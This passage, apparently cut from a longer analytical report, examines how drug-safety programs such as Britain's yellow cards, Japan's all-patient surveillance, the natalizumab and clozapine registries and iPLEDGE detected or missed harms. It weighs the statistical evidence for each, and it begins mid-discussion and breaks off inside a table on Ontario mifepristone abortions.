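A rate of 1 in 1,000 was not enough to show that the therapy caused the cancers, because people with the blood cancers that CAR-T treats already have a raised risk of T-cell cancer. Two studies estimated that up to 0.15% of such patients develop one without the therapy. Tests of the tumors provided stronger evidence. Doctors had tested 19 of the 38 patients' tumors for the inserted gene. Seven tumors consisted of cells that carried it, seven had no trace of it, and five contained only small amounts, probably from treated cells that had moved into the tumor. The reviewers judged the therapy a probable cause in the first seven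 cases and only a possible cause in 13 others, mostly because those tumors had not been tested. They now require manufacturers to have a process for getting tumors tested.

The American REMS programs contributed little to this discovery. They certified hospitals and required them to keep a drug on hand to treat the severe immune reactions that can occur within days of an infusion. The cancers typically appeared months later, and doctors reported them through the same channels they would have used for any drug.

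FDA ended the programs in 2025 because specialists had learned to manage the immediate reactions. It kept its main way of finding T-cell cancers, since doctors can still report new cases. The warning about these cancers also stayed on the label.

### British plans for a staged launch

In all three cases, patients had already taken the drug in large numbers, or were about to, when the warning came. In the 1970s several British doctors proposed launching new drugs in stages. Their main reason was practolol, a heart drug that went on sale in 1970. A minister told Parliament that the government's safety committee learned in June 1974 that the drug might damage the skin and eyes (Hansard). By the end of that year the manufacturer, ICI, had received 164 reports, some of dangerous scarring inside the abdomen. The yellow card system was running throughout, but ICI did not withdraw the tablets until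 1976, after about a million patient-years of use and more than 1,000 injuries.

The proposals went by several names, including "monitored", "recorded", "registered" and "restricted" release. They differed mainly in how firmly they would limit the drug's first users:

- The clinical pharmacologist Colin Dollery wanted a register of patients and a large initial quota. The drug would go on general sale only once the quota was full, and patients would describe their symptoms in postal questionnaires.
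- The Medicines Commission, which advised the government, was working on a plan to monitor the first 2,500 patients to take a new drug.
- William Inman, a drug safety specialist, wanted to follow a fixed number of patients for a fixed period, ideally without restricting who could prescribe or take the drug.
- Lawson and Henry (1977), in *Monitoring adverse reactions to new drugs*, suggested checking family doctors' records every year for five years and comparing the patients with similar people.

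Dollery's quota comes closest to a limited preview of an AI model. The strength of Inman's plan was that doctors would record every adverse event, whether or not they thought the drug had caused it. A doctor who sees one patient with dry, sore eyes has no reason to blame a heart drug, but a researcher who sees the same complaint in 30 of 5,000 patients taking it might suspect a link. By June 1979 the safety committee was consulting on a similar plan for a sample of patients (Hansard (1979)).

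Britain had by then tried a more modest kind of monitored release. Teeling Smith, who directed a research office founded by the drug industry, summarized a 1977 review of 15 schemes. The government had imposed eight as a condition of approval, and companies had volunteered for the other seven. Most limited the drug to hospital specialists, who filled in a form about each patient. The schemes lasted from three months to two years and typically covered 1,000 patients or fewer. In one case the government asked for 10,000 patients, then settled for 1,000 because the larger number was impractical. The review concluded that the schemes had produced "minimal" new information on adverse reactions.

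The size of the schemes largely explains this result. If none of 1,000 patients suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330, by the rule of three. Most of the schemes were also designed to detect one suspected reaction rather than unexpected ones. Practolol injured roughly one person per 1,000 patient-years, but symptoms often took two to three years to appear, so a scheme that followed 1,000 people for two years would probably have ended before the one or two expected cases showed symptoms.

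Larger schemes would have cost far more. Monitoring 1,000 patients cost at least £100,000. By one estimate, following 100,000 patients for three years, for each of 20 new drugs a year, would have cost £240 million annually, more than the British drug industry spent on research and development.

A direct comparison came with benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug launched in 1980. *Adverse Reactions and the Community* (Teeling Smith, 1982) describes how Inman's research unit in Southampton asked 9,000 doctors about 16,000 patients taking benoxaprofen or one other new drug. The more than 7,000 forms returned included three cases of liver damage possibly linked to benoxaprofen. About two cases would have occurred anyway in people of those ages, and one extra case was too few to base a warning on.

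Meanwhile, the yellow card scheme had received 3,500 reports on benoxaprofen, including 61 deaths, about half of them from liver failure. The government suspended the drug in August 1982. About 500,000 people had taken it, so there was about one reported death per 8,000 patients. At that rate, even if all 7,000 forms had been about benoxaprofen, less than one death would have been expected among those patients.

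The yellow cards did better because they drew on every patient in the country. If doctors report only 6% of cases among 500,000 patients, the expected number of reports is the same as from complete follow-up of 30,000. Doctors probably reported a larger share of benoxaprofen cases, since the drug was constantly in the news. With this method, however, half a million people took the drug before the government acted.

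### Gefitinib and Japan's monitored launches

In October 2001 Japan introduced early post-marketing phase vigilance. For the first six months after a drug's launch, company representatives repeatedly visit hospitals to remind doctors of its risks and ask them to report serious reactions at once. The scheme speeds up spontaneous reporting but does not limit how many patients receive the drug.

The lung cancer drug gefitinib went on sale in Japan in July 2002, and doctors soon reported many cases of interstitial lung disease, an inflammation and scarring of the lungs that can make it impossible to breathe. In October, the manufacturer, AstraZeneca, sent Japanese doctors an emergency safety letter. The disease developed quickly, which made its link to the drug easier to notice. Half the cases in Japan began within 24 days of the first dose, and about a third of cases worldwide were fatal (*Gefitinib-induced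 interstitial pneumonia*).

Earlier trials had hinted at this risk. According to *Emerging ethnic differences in lung cancer therapy*, two Japanese participants, about 2% of the Japanese group, had developed severe lung disease, and no participants from other countries had. Two larger trials then found no obvious difference between gefitinib and a placebo.

Gefitinib had also been through something like a very large preview, a compassionate-use program that supplied the unapproved drug to more than 39,000 patients outside Japan who had few other options. *Interstitial lung disease associated with drug therapy* gives the reported rate of lung disease in that program as about 0.3%. The rate among a similar number of patients in Japan was about 1.9%, or about 740 cases compared with 120. Differences in reporting may account for some of the gap, but even a preview this large can badly understate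 a risk if later users differ from the first.

Even the Japanese figure was probably too low. Researchers who followed defined groups of Japanese patients found higher rates:

| Method | Japanese patients | Rate of lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Reports after launch | About 39,000 | 1.9% |
| Review of consecutive patients at 84 institutions | 1,976 | 3.5% |
| Post-marketing study | 3,322 | 5.8% |

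The last figure, from *Cancer Phenotype Diagnosis and Drug Efficacy within Japanese Health Care*, is three times the first. Doctors who had heard the warnings may have diagnosed milder cases, and the studies may have defined the disease differently. Still, the reports that drew attention to the danger within months were a poor measure of the risk.

For some drugs Japan goes further and requires all-patient surveillance, in which the manufacturer collects data on everyone who receives the drug for a period after launch. *Clinical features and risk factors of panitumumab-induced interstitial lung disease* describes how this worked for panitumumab, a cancer drug launched in June 2010. Doctors registered each patient by fax before the first dose. If the patient had a history of lung disease, a committee wrote back advising the doctor to reconsider or avoid treatment. A separate group reviewed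 the lung injuries that occurred. The scheme therefore recorded how many patients were treated, which spontaneous reports do not, and it may also have prevented some injuries.

Japan still uses the method. When the cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan went on sale there in May 2020, surveillance covered every patient until February 2022, and doctors reported each possible case of lung disease (*Clinical and imaging features of interstitial lung disease in cancer patients*). Neither launch followed Dollery's plan to delay general sale until a first quota of patients was filled.

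## Registries that enroll every patient: natalizumab and clozapine

Japan's all-patient surveillance is temporary, but FDA required the makers of natalizumab and clozapine to enroll every American patient for as long as the restrictions lasted. The natalizumab registry led to a finding about safer dosing that could hardly have come from smaller datasets. The clozapine registry produced useful results in the 1990s, but by 2024 its data were so poor that FDA could not tell whether the program reduced harm.

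### The natalizumab program

Natalizumab (Tysabri) returned to the market in 2006 under a restricted program named TOUCH (Tysabri Outreach: Unified Commitment to Health), after cases of the brain infection PML had halted sales. Both prescribers and patients must enroll. The program warns them about PML, discourages them from combining natalizumab with other drugs that suppress the immune system, and monitors patients for serious infections.

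Natalizumab suits a registry because patients receive it as an infusion, normally every four weeks, instead of taking pills home. TOUCH holds the date and dose of every infusion, along with each patient's age, sex and earlier use of immunosuppressants. Since 2012 it has also collected the results of blood tests for antibodies to the JC virus, which causes PML. A positive test means the patient has caught the virus at some point. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* puts the risk of PML below 0.1 per 1,000 for patients without antibodies, and as high as 23 per 1,000 for patients who have antibodies, have taken natalizumab for more than two years and have used immunosuppressants before.

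Patients continued to develop PML despite these precautions. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 42 cases worldwide by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015, and NYU Langone Health reports 756 by January 2018. In the United States, the only country TOUCH covers, cases increased from 2009 to 2015, and their incidence then stayed level until 2023. Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) reports the researchers' view that doctors had begun to consider risk factors when choosing treatments. These trends cannot show how many cases TOUCH itself prevented, because every American patient was in the program, leaving no comparison group.

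### Longer gaps between infusions

Some doctors began to space infusions more than four weeks apart, hoping to lower the risk of PML without losing the drug's benefit. Other patients had late infusions because of illness or vacations. *Extended interval dosing of natalizumab in multiple sclerosis* (2016) compared the two schedules in about 2,000 patients from several clinics. Four patients on the standard schedule developed PML, and none did on the longer one. If the groups had been equal in size and the schedule had made no difference, all four cases would have fallen in the standard group 1 time in 16.

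Ryerson, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of natalizumab-associated PML in patients with MS is reduced*, turned to the TOUCH database for larger numbers. By June 2017 it covered 90,038 patients, of whom 35,521 had JC virus antibodies and were eligible for the study. The researchers left out anyone who had ever gone more than 12 weeks, or less than three, between infusions. Nobody knew which feature of a schedule might affect PML, so they defined "longer gaps" in three ways and ran a separate comparison for each. The Hospitalist gives the number of cases in each group:

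| Definition of longer gaps | PML cases, longer gaps | PML cases, standard schedule | Estimated reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15 infusions in the last 18 months | 3 of 1,988 patients | 89 of 13,132 | 94% |
| At most 10 infusions a year for at least six months in a row, at any time | 12 of 3,331 | 71 of 15,424 | 88% |
| At most 10 infusions a year on average, over the whole treatment | 0 of 815 | 96 of 23,168 | No reliable estimate |

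Patients in the longer-gap groups went an average of 35 to 43 days between infusions, compared with about 30 days in the standard groups, so an extra week or two may be enough to lower the risk considerably.

The estimated reductions depend heavily on statistical adjustment. In the comparison based on six months of longer gaps at any time, 3.6 of every 1,000 longer-gap patients developed PML, only 22% fewer than the 4.6 of every 1,000 on the standard schedule. But the longer-gap patients had typically been on natalizumab for 56 months and the others for 26, and PML is very rare in the first two years. Ryerson and colleagues therefore used Cox regression, which compares patients who have been in treatment for the same length of time. They also adjusted for age, sex, earlier immunosuppressants, the year treatment began and the number of infusions so far. Adjusting for the number of infusions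 is open to question, because longer gaps themselves mean fewer infusions by a given date.

### How far to trust the estimate

The 94% figure probably overstates the benefit. Most patients in the longer-gap groups had begun on the standard schedule. In the comparison that produced this figure, they typically had 37 infusions over almost three years before their doctors lengthened the gaps. Patients who developed PML during those years usually had no chance to switch. The longer-gap group therefore included many people who had already taken the drug for years without developing PML, and the analysis counted those years toward the longer schedule.

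The study reports PML rates at each stage of treatment for patients who had not used immunosuppressants before, which allows a rough check. Between the 49th and 72nd infusions, when fewer of the longer-gap patients were still on their original schedule, the standard group's rates would have produced about 6 cases in the 94% comparison and about 10 in the 88% comparison. The actual numbers were 2 and 4, reductions of 66% and 61%. These reductions are still large, but they are based on very few cases.

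The same calculation shows that the absence of PML among the 815 patients is only weak evidence that longer gaps between infusions reduce the risk. At the standard group's rates, these patients would have had only about two cases over their first 72 infusions. Even if longer gaps had no effect, there would be a 14% chance of seeing none.

Other biases may have hidden some of the benefit. Doctors tend to lengthen the gaps for patients they consider at high risk, including those with high levels of JC virus antibodies. Figures in *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* imply that patients with the highest levels have about 17 times the risk of those with the lowest. TOUCH does not have antibody levels for every patient, so the researchers could not adjust for them. Also, 8 of the 13 patients who developed PML after a period of longer gaps had been back on the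 standard schedule for at least 28 weeks before their diagnosis.

When the researchers also included patients who had once gone more than 12 weeks without an infusion and PML cases from before 2012, the estimated reductions ranged from 84% to 92%. The result therefore did not depend on leaving them out, but including them does not remove the bias from patients who switched after years without PML.

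Biogen, the manufacturer, funded the study and owns the data, and eight of the 15 authors were its employees. A medical writer paid by Biogen wrote the first draft. The company had an interest in the result, because a safer schedule could keep patients on natalizumab who would otherwise stop. The team guarded against one kind of manipulation by settling its definitions and methods before linking the infusion records to the PML cases. Biogen has a procedure for sharing data with outside researchers, but anyone who wants to repeat the analysis needs its cooperation.

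The team, which still includes Biogen employees, has updated the analysis every year. *Natalizumab Extended Interval Dosing (EID) is Associated with a Reduced Risk* (Ryerson, Foley and colleagues, 2023) used data to June 2022 and estimated reductions of 86%, 80% and 96% under the three definitions. A year later, *Reduced Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) with Natalizumab Extended Interval Dosing* estimated 87%, 81% and 97%. The estimates are stable mostly because most of the patients are the same. The 2023 data added at most 16% to any longer-gap group and 3% to any standard group, so the updates do not independently confirm the earlier results.

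TOUCH records harm but not benefit, so it could not show whether natalizumab still controls multiple sclerosis when doctors give it less often. The randomized NOVA trial compared infusions every six weeks with infusions every four weeks. After 72 weeks, patients on the six-week schedule had an average of 0.20 new or growing brain lesions, compared with 0.05 on the four-week schedule, according to Neurology Times. The difference was not statistically significant, and two patients accounted for most of it. One of the two had developed PML without symptoms, so longer gaps between infusions do not eliminate the risk of PML. About 97% of patients on each schedule had no relapse, according to *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*.

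### Why it took a complete registry

A randomized trial would have avoided the biases in TOUCH, but it would have needed about 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even an 80% reduction in PML between the 13th and 36th infusions. Only about 0.7 per 1,000 patients on the standard schedule developed PML during that period of nearly two years.

Spontaneous reports would have revealed the PML cases, but not how many patients were on each dosing schedule. Insurers' billing records include infusion dates but usually not antibody test results, and each insurer covers only some of the patients.

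A registry that enrolled one patient in ten would also have been too small. In the comparison based on the last 18 months, it would have included about 200 patients with longer gaps between doses. Even if those gaps had no effect on the risk of PML, there would have been about a 40% chance of finding no cases among these patients.

TOUCH recorded every infusion. Some doctors departed from the standard dosing schedule for their own reasons, and years later researchers could use the records to find out what had happened to patients on other schedules, even though the program wasn't designed to compare them. A list of everyone who had ever taken natalizumab would have let researchers calculate the overall rate of PML, but not discover a way to lower it.

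### Clozapine in the 1990s

Findings from the clozapine registry also changed treatment. FDA was concerned about the risk of agranulocytosis (called severe neutropenia in newer documents), which means having fewer than 500 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, per microliter of blood.

In 1997 Novartis, which Sandoz had become part of, analyzed the records of 96,821 American clozapine patients, some of whom it had followed for more than five years. FDA describes the results in a November 2024 briefing document for outside advisers. During the first six months of treatment, the rate of severe neutropenia was 8.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years. It fell to 0.7 between six months and two years, and to 0.2 after three and a half years. Even that lowest rate was about 30 to 70 times the rate in the general population.

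Until then, patients had needed a blood test every week throughout treatment. In 1998 FDA allowed testing every two weeks after the first six months, and in 2005 every four weeks after the first year. Over ten years of treatment, these changes cut the number of tests from about 520 to 156. FDA's advisers had recommended in 1997 that the tests become optional after a year, but FDA continued to require them. Novartis had estimated that if all testing stopped after six months, there would be 3.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years, similar to the rate for sulfasalazine, which doctors could prescribe without mandatory tests.

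Patients who developed severe neutropenia also became much less likely to die. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly testing in place, about 3% of 585 cases had been fatal. FDA concludes that testing saves lives, which is probably right, but the two percentages exaggerate the effect because regular tests also catch cases before patients feel ill. Without them, doctors would mostly have noticed patients who already had serious infections.

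### Six programs become one

As other companies began to sell clozapine, each set up its own program. By 2008 there were six, and a doctor or pharmacist had to enroll separately for each manufacturer's version. FDA decided in 2012 that the companies should share one, and approved the shared program in September 2015. CPMG's *Clozapine REMS* (2024), the briefing document from the Clozapine Product Manufacturers Group, lists eight companies.

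The manufacturers had 90 days to combine records on about 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patients. The website malfunctioned, callers waited a long time for help, and many patients had trouble getting their medicine. Psychosis can return rapidly when clozapine treatment is interrupted, so FDA used enforcement discretion, which meant that the rules stayed in place but FDA did not enforce all of them against pharmacies. The table shows which rules FDA says it enforced at different times.

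| Condition for dispensing | November 2015 | May 2016 | February 2019 | November 2021 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is enrolled | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The last neutrophil count on file is acceptable, or the doctor has approved continuing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The prescriber and pharmacy are certified | No | No | Yes | No |
| The last neutrophil count is recent enough | No | No | No | No |

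The rule that FDA never enforced, which required a recent blood count before dispensing, had been central to the original "no blood, no drug" system. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that enforcing it would leave 52% of patients unable to get clozapine. Many of these patients may have had the test, but their doctors had not entered the result. FDA considered it worse to deny them the drug than to let pharmacists call the doctor and use their judgment.

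In 2021 the manufacturers hired a new contractor to run the program. While preparing to transfer the database, they found so many duplicate and incomplete records that every prescriber, pharmacy and patient had to enroll again. The new system caused more interruptions, and in November FDA stopped enforcing the conditions for dispensing, so patients could get clozapine whether or not they, their doctor or their pharmacy took part. FDA estimated in 2024 that about 65% of outpatients were still participating.

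Pharmacists could also use formal exceptions. If a doctor's monthly form was overdue, a pharmacist with a recent, acceptable blood count could still obtain authorization for an enrolled patient, up to three times a year. A temporary exception did the same for patients who had not yet enrolled. Through these exceptions, 64,208 patients had access to clozapine during the two most recent reporting periods, which ran from 2021 to May 2024. FDA had said in its briefing document that full enforcement could delay or stop treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year, but FDA (2024) withdrew that figure in a list of corrections and gave the number of exceptions instead. Without the exceptions, some of the 64,208 patients might still have received the drug, since their doctors might have sent the missing form in time.

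### Reported blood tests and billed blood tests

From late 2021, doctors in the program filled in a monthly form for every patient, giving the patient's neutrophil counts and stating whether they were testing as often as the label recommends. For about 96% of the patients with forms, the doctor reported testing that often. From April 2022 onward, more than 90% also had the expected number of test results on file.

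To check these reports, FDA used Sentinel, its system for studying insurers' records. The researchers looked for bills for neutrophil tests among people starting clozapine, who should have had one before treatment and then about four a month for six months:

| New episodes of clozapine treatment | January 2010 to September 2015 | October 2015 to 2019 | 2020 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test in the 30 days before treatment | 69% | 65% | 63% |
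| No tests in the first six months | 16% | 20% | 22% |
| Median tests per month, among those with any | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Never more than 10 days between tests | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Never more than 33 days between tests | 41% | 38% | 36% |

The 96% figure and Sentinel's figure of under 10% cover different patients and use different standards, so comparing them does not show that doctors exaggerated how many patients they tested properly. The 96% covers patients at every stage of treatment, most of whom probably needed only one test a month, and only those whose doctors sent in forms. Sentinel's figures cover the first six months, the most demanding period, and include patients outside the program. They also use a much stricter standard, under which a single gap of 11 days was enough to move a patient out of the group with perfect adherence.

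Billing records also miss some tests, because hospitals and other institutions often charge a single price for a stay and do not bill separately for blood tests. The researchers counted anyone who had gone 30 days without filling a prescription as a new patient, and some of these people may have been long-term users who needed fewer tests. When they required six months without clozapine instead, the median rose to between 3.1 and 3.8 tests a month, and 12% to 17% of episodes had perfect adherence.

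The years before October 2015 are a useful check on the method. The manufacturers' separate programs were then supposed to require a blood test for each supply of clozapine, yet only 10% of episodes had perfect adherence in the billing records. Either the programs supplied many patients without the required tests, or the records missed many tests, or both. Billed tests later became less frequent as enforcement weakened, but the last period also included the COVID-19 pandemic, when FDA allowed doctors to skip tests. The decline therefore does not show how much the program's rules had contributed to testing.

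Another team, from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the FDA, found similar results in three other insurance databases. Among 62,003 people starting clozapine, 63% had a test beforehand. The median was 2.1 tests a month in the first six months and 1.1 in the second year, when the label calls for about one. Doctors tested most patients, but not often enough in the first six months, when the danger was greatest.

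### False cases and missing outcomes

The program's counts of severe neutropenia were even less reliable than its reports of testing. The manufacturers' first five reports on the shared program each listed between 94 and 241 patients. The sixth, which covered roughly the first year of the new system, listed 5,467. That would have been about 5% of patients with an authorized prescription, far more than any other evidence suggested.

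Much of the increase came from confusion over units. The form used neutrophils per microliter, but many laboratories report thousands per microliter. A doctor who copied a healthy result of 8 (meaning 8,000) therefore recorded one of the lowest counts possible. In March 2022 the manufacturers added a prompt for users to confirm any value below 100. The seventh report, which covered 18 months, still listed 1,324 patients with severe neutropenia.

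The mistakes also spread to FDA's general database of suspected side effects, because the manufacturers forwarded these cases as spontaneous reports. By August 2024 the manufacturers had corrected or canceled 380 reports and could not confirm another 5,766. FDA searched for counts below 10 in patients who had no complications and whose doctors had not changed their treatment, and found 2,512 more reports that were probably wrong. Anyone who used the database to check whether clozapine had become more dangerous would have seen a large increase that was mostly false.

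The program also produced little information about what happened to patients who were harmed. The form asked whether neutropenia from clozapine had caused an adverse event, and doctors answered "yes" for 319 patients in the sixth report and 390 in the seventh. The program's staff then contacted the doctors for details, but learned the outcomes of only seven of those roughly 709 patients. Three were still ill and four had recovered, one of them from a bowel obstruction. The staff could not determine whether the others had developed an infection or died, although one of the program's official goals was to establish clozapine's long-term safety.

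TOUCH had some practical advantages over the clozapine program. It covered a single product, and medical staff gave every dose. Clozapine comes as tablets from several companies, and about 28,000 pharmacies dispensed it. The clozapine program could record that it had authorized a prescription, but not whether the patient collected or took the tablets. Ryerson's team also took its PML cases from a separate safety database instead of relying on numbers that busy doctors typed into a form.

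### Better evidence from ordinary medical records

To estimate the risk more reliably, FDA worked with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose hospitals and clinics keep records of patients' prescriptions, laboratory results and medical notes. The study followed 6,488 people who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023. Blood tests identified 32 cases of severe neutropenia during the first period of treatment. Researchers then read the medical records and excluded seven cases: four patients were having chemotherapy, two results were probably laboratory errors and one patient had active cancer. About 0.4% of patients developed severe neutropenia within a year, and two died of infections or other complications, probably because clozapine had lowered their neutrophils.

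The VA covered only a small fraction of American clozapine patients, most of them men, but researchers could use its records to answer questions that they could not answer with the national registry. The VA received nearly all test results directly from laboratories, so nobody had to copy them into a form, and researchers could look up what happened to patients afterward. The results also supported the registry's findings from the 1990s. The VA found 9.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years in the first three months and 4.1 in the next three, in line with Novartis's average of 8.6 for the first six. After five years the VA's rate was higher than Novartis's, but it was based on very few patients.

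Insurance records were much weaker on this point because they could show whether doctors ordered tests but rarely included the results. FDA found 164,971 new episodes of clozapine treatment in Sentinel, but complete neutrophil results for only 2,223 of them. Diagnosis codes were a poor substitute because nine of the ten patients whose bills gave a diagnosis of severe neutropenia had no test result to support it.

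None of these studies could separate the effect of the program from the effect of testing. FDA was confident that regular blood counts prevent deaths, but it did not know how many of those counts doctors would have ordered without the program, because it had no comparable group of American patients whose doctors had never been subject to it.

### The vote and the end of the program

The program also had drawbacks. In a survey of 196 doctors who prescribed clozapine, 60% said the blood-test requirement often delayed treatment, although 68% thought its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. Clozapine is the only drug approved for schizophrenia that has not responded to other medicines. Between 814,000 and 1.2 million Americans may have this form of the illness, but fewer than 148,000 people received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023. The program was only one reason for this low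 use. Many doctors lack experience with clozapine or worry about its other side effects, and some patients refuse frequent blood tests. Prescriptions also stayed fairly steady through the disruption of 2021.

On November 19, 2024, FDA asked a panel of outside advisers whether safe use of clozapine still required doctors to document blood counts and pharmacies to verify them. The panel voted 14 to 1 that it did not, and by the same margin that doctors no longer needed training through the drug's safety program. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most members expected doctors to go on testing, as they do with other dangerous drugs that have no such program. Some thought testing might become less regular, but considered this a smaller danger than leaving severe schizophrenia untreated. The member who wanted to keep the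 verification rule suggested limiting it to the first 18 weeks, when neutropenia is most likely.

FDA ended the clozapine program on June 13, 2025. FDA (2025) said that severe neutropenia was still a risk, but that the label, including its most prominent warning and a new guide for patients, was enough to manage it. The label still recommends the same schedule of blood tests. Doctors no longer report the results to a central program, and pharmacists can dispense clozapine without checking them. Insurers and the VA still keep records of these tests, so researchers can measure how often doctors order the tests for patients who started treatment after the program ended.

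## Comparisons with and without restrictions: isotretinoin and mifepristone

Researchers had no comparison group for the clozapine program, but they have been able to make comparisons for two other drugs. Isotretinoin treats severe acne but causes serious birth defects, and American doctors have prescribed it under two sets of rules, the second much stricter. Mifepristone ends early pregnancies, and Canada dropped its special restrictions in 2017 while the United States kept some.

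### What iPLEDGE added to the isotretinoin rules

From 2002, American doctors prescribed isotretinoin under a program called SMART (System to Manage Accutane Related Teratogenicity; Accutane was the drug's best-known brand). The doctor put a sticker on each prescription to confirm that the patient had tested negative for pregnancy, and pharmacists were supposed to refuse prescriptions without one. No central system checked that the test had taken place.

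iPLEDGE replaced the stickers with a central database in March 2006. Patients, doctors, pharmacies and suppliers must all register, according to *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex*. Every month, the doctor of a patient who can become pregnant confirms in the database that she has had counseling and a negative test and is using two forms of contraception. The patient then confirms her contraception herself. Both must do this within seven days of the test, and the pharmacy needs an authorization from the system before it dispenses the drug. A patient can also declare complete abstinence instead of using contraception.

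Dermatologists reported spending up to twice as much time on iPLEDGE as on SMART, according to HMP Global Learning Network. They also objected that men had to take part in a program meant to prevent exposure during pregnancy. Patients could avoid the program by buying the drug online, although the rules prohibited this.

### Pregnancies before and after 2006

In *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) compared the two programs among California members of Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. They included every patient who could become pregnant and filled at least one isotretinoin prescription between March 2004 and February 2008, two years on either side of the change. Across 9,912 courses of treatment, they found 29 pregnancies exposed to the drug, or 2.9 per 1,000 courses. They found no evidence that iPLEDGE had significantly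 reduced the risk. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* wrongly reports that the risk fell significantly.

With only 29 exposures, the study could have detected only a very large effect. If each program had covered half of the courses, a statistically significant result would have required exposures to fall from 21 to 8, a drop of about 60%. If iPLEDGE had prevented a third of exposures, the chance of a significant result would have been only about 12%. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 40,000 courses under each program, eight times as many as Kaiser had. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that the numbers were small, that their patients might not be typical, and that other changes over the four years might have affected the result.

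The study also compared one restricted program with another. SMART already called for pregnancy tests and contraception, so even a precise result would have shown only the added effect of the database and monthly confirmations.

BWH Bulletin's *Despite Risks, Pregnancies Persist Among Women Taking Acne Drug* (2019) describes Tkachenko and colleagues' analysis of national data on pregnancies among isotretinoin users reported to the FDA from 1997 to 2017. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE began, and after 2011 they ranged from 218 to 310 a year. Reports of abortions and fetal defects also fell.

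Several things besides iPLEDGE could have produced the 60% to 72% decline in the number of reported pregnancies. Teenage pregnancy was falling nationally, and more women were using long-acting birth control and emergency contraception. Isotretinoin prescriptions also declined after iPLEDGE began, so the rate of reported pregnancies fell less than the number. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* gives the rate as 0.65% in iPLEDGE's first year and between 0.3% and 0.5% a year afterward, a drop of between a quarter and a half.

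Reporting probably changed too. iPLEDGE included a pregnancy registry, so FDA may have begun to hear about a larger share of pregnancies when the program started. That would help explain why reports peaked in the program's first year, and it makes the years before 2006 a poor baseline.

One way to avoid the reporting problem is to look at what patients did. Researchers who studied American prescription records from 2004 to 2008 found a small but statistically significant increase in women filling contraceptive prescriptions alongside isotretinoin immediately after iPLEDGE began, but no significant change over the longer term. Prescription records don't show condom use or abstinence, so this is only a partial check on the program's main rule.

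Canada provides another comparison, because its pregnancy prevention program was voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarizes a study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces, who had 102,308 courses of isotretinoin. Depending on how the researchers defined pregnancy, 186 to 367 patients became pregnant during treatment, or 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses. The California rate of 2.9 is near the middle of that range.

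This suggests that making the program mandatory did not have a large effect. But the two studies counted pregnancies differently, and the count depends heavily on the method. When the Canadian researchers extended their follow-up to 42 weeks, they found 1,473 pregnancies. The two populations may also have differed in age, sexual activity and access to contraception.

### A failed system change and looser rules

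In 2021 the company that ran iPLEDGE's pharmacy system decided to stop supporting the program, and the manufacturers had to move every user's data to a new contractor. FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* reports that the system closed for a weekend, and that many doctors, patients and pharmacists could not log in after it reopened on December 13. The old and new records had not merged properly, the call center had long waits, and many patients' treatment was interrupted.

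FDA proposed two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers replied that they could not implement them quickly. Instead, the manufacturers created a tool that let doctors send patients a login link. A month after the launch, they reported that most users had access again, although FDA noted that much work remained. FDA had suspended the clozapine checks a month earlier in a similar crisis, but did not announce a suspension for isotretinoin. A break in acne treatment is less dangerous than a break in treatment for psychosis, and a single dose of isotretinoin in early pregnancy can do permanent damage.

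FDA had been more flexible about pregnancy tests. It let some patients test at home during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in October 2023 it said it would continue to use enforcement discretion. The following month it told the manufacturers to change the rules permanently. Citeline's *Isotretinoin REMS Modifications Show How Advisory Panel Can Push FDA* credits outside advisers, who met in March 2023, with persuading the agency to go further than it had seemed willing to.

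FDA approved the new rules in February 2026:

- Doctors can let patients test at home during and after treatment, but tests before the first dose must take place in a medical setting.
- A patient who fails to collect her first prescription within seven days can repeat the test at once. Under the old rules she had to wait 19 days.
- Doctors no longer have to record monthly counseling for patients who cannot become pregnant.

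The changes were due to start on August 8, 2026. FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026) moved the date to November 15 to give the manufacturers more time to test the system.

Home testing could increase the number of exposed pregnancies if some patients misread or falsify results, and doctors who allow it must take steps to prevent this. It could also reduce the number of patients who give up on the program and buy the drug elsewhere. FDA will struggle to determine which effect is larger. In its 2023 letter, it also told the manufacturers to stop documenting how each pregnancy ended and what happened to the fetus, so the program will collect less information about harm as its checks loosen.

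### Mifepristone in Ontario

Mifepristone blocks a hormone that sustains pregnancy, and patients take it with a second drug, misoprostol. It first went on sale in Canada in January 2017, under restrictions like the American ones. According to Healio's *Abortion complications did not increase after Canada removed mifepristone restrictions* (2021), only specially trained doctors who had registered with the manufacturer could dispense it, and they had to watch the patient take it. By November 7, 2017, Canada had removed the restrictions, so any doctor or nurse practitioner could prescribe mifepristone, any pharmacist could dispense it, and patients could take it at home.

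Schummers and colleagues studied abortions in Ontario, where public insurance covers abortion and the treatment of complications. They linked records of prescriptions, doctors' visits and hospital care for 314,859 abortions between January 2012 and March 2020, and looked for problems in the six weeks after each one.

| | No mifepristone (2012 to 2016) | Restricted (January to November 2017) | Ordinary prescription (November 2017 to March 2020) |
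|---|---|---|---|
| Abortions | 195,183 | 35,644 | 84,032 |
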